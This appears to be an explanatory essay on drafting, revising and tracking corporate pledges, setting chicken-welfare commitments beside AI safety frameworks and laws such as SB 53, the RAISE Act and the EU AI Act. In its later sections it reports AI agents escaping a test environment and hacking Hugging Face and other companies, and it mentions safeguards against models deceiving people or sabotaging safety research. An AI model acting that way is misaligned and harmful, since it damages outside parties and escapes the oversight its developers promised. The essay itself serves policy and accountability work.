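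The chicken pledge combines a broad standard with precise rules. Signatories promise to use breeds that "demonstrate higher welfare outcomes", and the text lists approved breeds and two test protocols through which other breeds can qualify. New breeds can therefore be added without the promise being weakened or rewritten. The protocol behind the British list measures growth rate, leg health and mortality, so it reflects what campaigners care about more closely than a simple rule about a bird's weight would.

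But a pledge that cites a fixed version of a standard can become outdated. The current Better Chicken Commitment cites the 2017 version of the RSPCA's protocol, but the charity issued a newer one, the *Broiler Breed Welfare Assessment Protocol* (2026), in June. A breed that passed the old version would satisfy the pledge even if it failed the new one. If the pledge cited "the latest version" instead, companies would be promising to meet requirements they had never seen. A reasonable compromise is for each new version to apply some months after it is published.

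Approvals can expire as well. According to RSPCA Assured's *Accepted meat chicken breeds*, most breeds in the scheme need retesting within eight years, and those accepted under an exemption within five. An AI test might need to be reviewed every six months.

The main text of an AI pledge should cover what rarely needs to change: who judges, when the results come out and what the company does if a model fails. The tests can go in an appendix that the certifier updates. The company could then adopt a better test without renegotiating its promise to publish the results.

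### Revising a pledge in the open

A notice period is the most useful protection against convenient last-minute changes to a pledge. A company could promise to announce any weakening 60 days before it takes effect, and to judge each model by the version of the pledge in force when that model's testing began. The security standard that Anthropic narrowed shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 would then still have applied to that model in full. California's law is weaker on this point because it lets a developer publish its reasons for a change up to 30 days after making it.

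Improvements should take effect immediately, so somebody has to decide which changes are improvements. The simplest rule is to treat every change as a weakening unless the outside judge disagrees. The judge could also waive the notice period in an emergency, such as when a published test turns out to contain dangerous information.

Old versions of a pledge should stay online with their dates. The campaigners behind the chicken standard publish a history of their changes to it, including one that might look like a retreat. In August 2022 they removed the fixed years from the standard wording. According to the Better Chicken Commitment history, this was to let new companies set their own deadlines, since the existing ones dated from more than five years earlier. A sceptic can compare this explanation with the current text, which still requires every company to set a deadline.

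A company's stated reasons for changing a pledge are more useful if it also says whether it would have broken the old version without the change. A change that avoids a breach may still be sensible, but readers should know that it did so. Compassion in World Farming similarly advises food companies that are likely to miss a cage-free deadline to be open about it and publish a new plan. The old date should stay on the page beside the new one.

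Listing each requirement separately also helps. When the owners of 18 British restaurant brands left the chicken pledge, World Animal Protection's *18 companies drop the Better Chicken Commitment* could identify the missing requirement on breeds as the most important one for the birds. The RSPCA's *Animal Welfare Must Be on the Menu*, an open letter to the companies, made the same complaint. If the restaurants had originally promised only "higher-welfare chicken", they could have dropped slower-growing breeds without changing the wording of their pledge.

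Progress reports should then cover every requirement on the list. Whole Foods Market's *Statement on broiler chicken welfare* has a table of yearly percentages for five parts of the pledge, four of them at 100% since 2022. The table leaves out breeds, which the company discusses separately, so a reader who looked only at the table would miss the most expensive part of the pledge.

### A drafting checklist

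1. Name the act and define which models it covers.
2. Cite a test by name and version, with the score that counts as dangerous.
3. If no good test exists, name the body that will approve one, and a test to use until then.
4. Specify who chooses and pays the judge, and when the judge's time limit starts.
5. Set a publication date before release, and count silence as a breach.
6. State what the company will do if the model fails.
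7. Reserve time and staff for dangers that the test doesn't cover.
8. Require notice and reasons for any weakening, and keep every old version online.
9. Describe one finding that would prove the company had broken the pledge. If nobody can think of one, rewrite the pledge.

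## Responding to a broken pledge or to silence

When a company appears not to have kept a pledge, a tracker or campaigner will usually find one of four things: the company broke it, the two sides interpret it differently, the evidence is missing, or the company has openly withdrawn it. Calling all four "broken promises" is unfair to some companies, and any company with a good defence can then use the error to discredit the tracker's or campaigner's other findings.

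### From finding to response

Before publishing, the tracker should save the pledge and the evidence, then write to the company. The letter should quote the pledge and ask a question the company can answer with a document, such as "What share of the eggs you bought in 2025, by volume, came from cage-free hens?" Two weeks is usually long enough to find a purchasing figure, though a shorter deadline is fair if people may be in danger. The tracker should publish the company's full reply beside the finding. If the company didn't reply, the tracker should say so and give the dates of the requests.

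A *proven breach* is the simplest case. If a supermarket promised to be 100% cage-free by the end of 2025 and then reports 60% for 2026, the tracker can write that the supermarket broke its pledge, state the shortfall and ask for a new date. The tracker should also record whether the company admitted the failure itself, because other companies will learn to hide their figures if an honest company gets the same headline as one that hid them.

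A *disputed reading* of a pledge needs more care. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and its chief executive said the model was the first to reach the "High" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project alleged that a "High" rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and possibly the California law.

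OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

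Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, outsiders can't confirm that it kept the pledge. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

A fair report of this dispute would include the sentence from the framework, both readings of it, and the date each side explained its reading. The timing counts against OpenAI because it published its clarification in the system card released with the model, when the narrower reading already suited it. A tracker can also hold OpenAI to that reading from now on. The next model that OpenAI rates "High" for hacking and also considers autonomous will need the safeguards under either reading.

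Fortune, which published Nolan's article, changed the headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the story. When a company disputes an allegation, a tracker should say so in the headline and put the denial near the top from the start.

When *evidence is missing*, the accurate finding is that nobody outside the company knows whether it kept its pledge. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) names companies in three sectors whose pledges are overdue, and criticizes the laggards for reporting "nothing". This pressure is fair as long as it accuses companies only of silence. Truthout's *Corporate “Cage-Free” Commitments Are Only Meaningful With Accountability* describes an older campaign that went further, giving "Rotten Egg" awards to companies that would not disclose their progress, including Omni Hotels & Resorts.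 A photo caption says Omni received its award for "deceiving customers and falling behind on animal welfare", but its silence didn't prove either charge. The campaign could have accurately said that Omni had promised cage-free eggs and wouldn't tell its guests how much progress it had made, which would have been embarrassing enough.

The tracker should record an *openly withdrawn pledge* with its old text, the date of withdrawal and the company's reasons. If the company had already missed the deadline, withdrawing doesn't undo the breach. If it withdraws before the deadline, it hasn't missed it but has still gone back on its word, and a campaign group that stopped its protests in return for the pledge is free to resume them. The tracker should keep counting withdrawn pledges in its totals, or companies would gain by withdrawing. A company that deletes its pledge page without explanation should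 get a letter asking whether the pledge still stands.

### When breaking a pledge pays

Suppose a company cares only about costs. It will keep a pledge if

*p* × *L* ≥ *S*

where *S* is what the company saves by breaking the pledge, *p* is the chance that someone detects and proves the breach, and *L* is what the company then loses in fines, customers and staff. Dividing both sides by *p* gives the loss needed to deter a breach, which is *S* ÷ *p*. If the chance of proof falls by half, the necessary loss doubles.

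All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Breach | Saving | Chance of proof | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supermarket sells caged eggs in cartons | $2 million | 80% | $2.5 million |
| The same supermarket uses caged liquid egg in its cakes | $2 million | 10% | $20 million |
| An AI developer skips a promised safety test, with no outside access | $50 million | 5% | $1 billion |
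| The developer skips the test with an auditor in the building | $50 million | 50% | $100 million |

The supermarket saves the same amount whether it breaks its pledge on eggs sold in cartons or on eggs used in cakes, but shoppers can check only the cartons. The AI developer saves more by skipping a test, because a test can delay a launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has said tighter security for training and evaluating its models caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

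The overall chance of proof is the chance that outsiders notice a problem multiplied by the chance that they can then prove a breach. In the third row, outsiders might have a 50% chance of noticing and, because the pledge is vaguely worded, a 10% chance of then proving a breach, which gives 5% overall. If better wording raised the 10% to 80%, the overall chance would be 40% and the necessary loss would fall from $1 billion to $125 million. Better wording helps a lot, but only if someone has a reasonable chance of noticing the problem.

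The model leaves out several things. Many managers will keep a pledge even when the formula favors breaking it, because they want to keep their word or worry about the harm a breach could do. Others may misjudge the chance of getting caught. In the third row, no penalty on the company could be large enough, because a start-up worth $200 million can't lose $1 billion. Heavier penalties also give a company more reason to destroy records or avoid creating them, which makes a breach harder to prove.

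The formula also leaves out the company's third choice, which is to withdraw the pledge. If withdrawal would cost the AI developer $10 million in bad publicity and the test would cost $50 million, the developer will prefer to withdraw, however large the penalty for a secret breach. Campaigners who want the safeguard, and not just honesty about whether it is in place, also have to make withdrawal cost more than keeping the pledge.

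Finally, the model leaves out harm to people outside the company. Skipping a test could save the company $50 million and put thousands of lives at risk, but that risk affects the company's decision only through the losses it expects for itself.

### Turning a company's own text into law

A legislature can make a voluntary pledge enforceable without writing any safeguards itself, by requiring a company to publish its safety plan and follow it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, does this. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single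 incident. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them.

A developer breaks the law if its framework promises a biology test before every release and it skips one, but probably not if the framework promises only to "consider" the test. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project described the law to Nolan as a low floor, since a company picks its own plan, may change it, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it. The law may add to companies' preference for vague pledges, since every precise sentence now carries a legal risk. Developers must justify material changes in public, which is a partial remedy because critics can see when a promise gets weaker.

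SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so if a court adopted The Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework, an honest misunderstanding might excuse OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but not the missing safeguards.

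Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. In the invented AI case, a single $1 million fine would not deter the developer even if proof were certain. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach might cost more than that. But a company probably has more to fear from other consequences of a lawsuit, such as orders to hand over documents and a public judgment.

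A tracker can't sue under the act, but it can send the attorney general a file with the framework, the evidence and the company's reply. After the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. That answer is not evidence for or against the allegation.

Officials don't routinely inspect developers under SB 53. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party compliance audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final act only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves evidence for a later investigation.

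The limits of SB 53 became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, losing control of a model is reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California in August to also require monitoring of models during development. One executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but would burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

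California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

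The lawsuit matters for other pledges because general consumer law can apply to a company's assurances wherever it makes them, including in a blog post outside its framework. The attorney general has also asked for an injunction, a court order that could make OpenAI change how it runs its tests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which is slightly stricter wording than California's. These developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new developer-funded office in the state's financial regulator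 will receive the reports. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final act does not require third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes.

Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

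The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as assessing and reducing the most serious risks, so a company can't escape them by rewriting its framework. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission can now demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company that ignores a tracker's letter risks bad publicity, but the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports.

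| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator | European Commission |
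| What officials can check | Whether the company published its framework and followed it | The same | Internal documents and the model itself |
| What the company still decides | Its thresholds, tests and safeguards | The same | Most methods, though the Commission can challenge them |

The European fines are large enough to affect the earlier calculation. A developer with $40 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion. With a 5% chance of proof, the expected loss from the maximum fine is $60 million, slightly more than the $50 million the developer would save by skipping the test. But the actual fine could be lower, and fines apply only to breaches of the AI Act, not to every promise a company makes.

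The Commission has not yet used these powers to punish a frontier developer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked other companies. Some lawyers doubt that the act covers such incidents, because it exempts research. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. Opening an investigation would not establish a breach. The Commission may lack the staff to do much of this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

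### What employees can reveal

Some breaches leave nothing for an outsider to find. A careful reader of a system card may notice that a developer ran only nine of ten promised tests. But if the developer ran the tenth on an older version of the model, perhaps only a few employees will know.

SB 53 protects some employees who report a broken AI safety pledge to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public or that the company has violated the act. Failing to follow its published framework is a violation, so an employee can report a broken pledge without showing that it put anyone in danger.

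The act also makes retaliation harder to defend. Employees who lose their jobs must show that their reporting more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and generally share the reports with directors every quarter.

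But the new protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A software engineer who notices that a colleague skipped a test may not qualify, though SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects employees who report legal violations. Contractors were dropped from the bill before it passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical but welcomes the secure channels and the requirement to tell staff their rights. New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

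SB 53's protections for employees who disclose information don't list journalists, campaigners or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. This gap matters because one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. A tracker that hears from an employee should therefore suggest talking to a lawyer before sending any documents.

The tracker also has to check the employee's account, because the employee may have seen only part of what happened or may not know that another team ran the test later. A dated record, a second witness or the company's answer would help, but asking the company can expose the source. A question that mentions the 3 March memo about the test's cancellation points to the few people who received it. It is safer to ask something anyone might ask, such as "On what date did you run the biology test on the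 released version?"

Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymous. A tracker may therefore never learn of an employee's report, even if it leads to a lawsuit.

### Accusing the innocent and excusing the silent

A tracker that wrongly accuses a company loses credibility, and every other company on its list can then point to the mistake. But excusing silence gives companies a reason to stay silent. The following calculation, again with invented numbers, compares these risks.

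Silence is weaker evidence of a broken pledge in AI security than in egg buying. Food companies that keep a cage-free pledge usually announce it, while AI developers can have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. Suppose 100 food companies had cage-free pledges due last year and half kept them. If 10 of the 50 that kept their pledge and 40 of the 50 that broke it were silent, a tracker that counted silence as a broken pledge would be wrong about 10 of the 50 silent companies, or 20%. Now suppose 100 AI developers made a security pledge and half kept it. If 30 of the 50 that kept it and 40 of the 50 that broke it were silent, the same rule would be wrong about 30 of the 70 silent developers, or 43%.

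False accusations also weaken the incentive to keep a pledge. Let *q* be the chance that critics successfully condemn a company that kept its word. Keeping the pledge lowers the company's risk only from *p* to *q*, so the deterrence condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* ≥ *S*. With a saving of $2 million and a 30% chance of proof, a loss of about $6.7 million is enough to deter a breach if critics never condemn an innocent company. If *q* is 10%, the necessary loss rises to $10 million.

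Excusing silence lowers *p* instead. The tracker should therefore continue to list silent companies by name, so that campaigners can ask those companies' customers and investors to demand the figure.

How sure a tracker should be before it writes "broke its pledge" depends on how much damage a false accusation does compared with a missed breach. If a false accusation does nine times as much damage, the tracker should be at least 90% sure. When it is less sure, it can make a narrower statement that it can prove. For example, a tracker that thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer skipped a promised test can't fairly write that the developer skipped it. But if the developer also promised to publish the result and hasn't, the tracker can report that with complete confidence.
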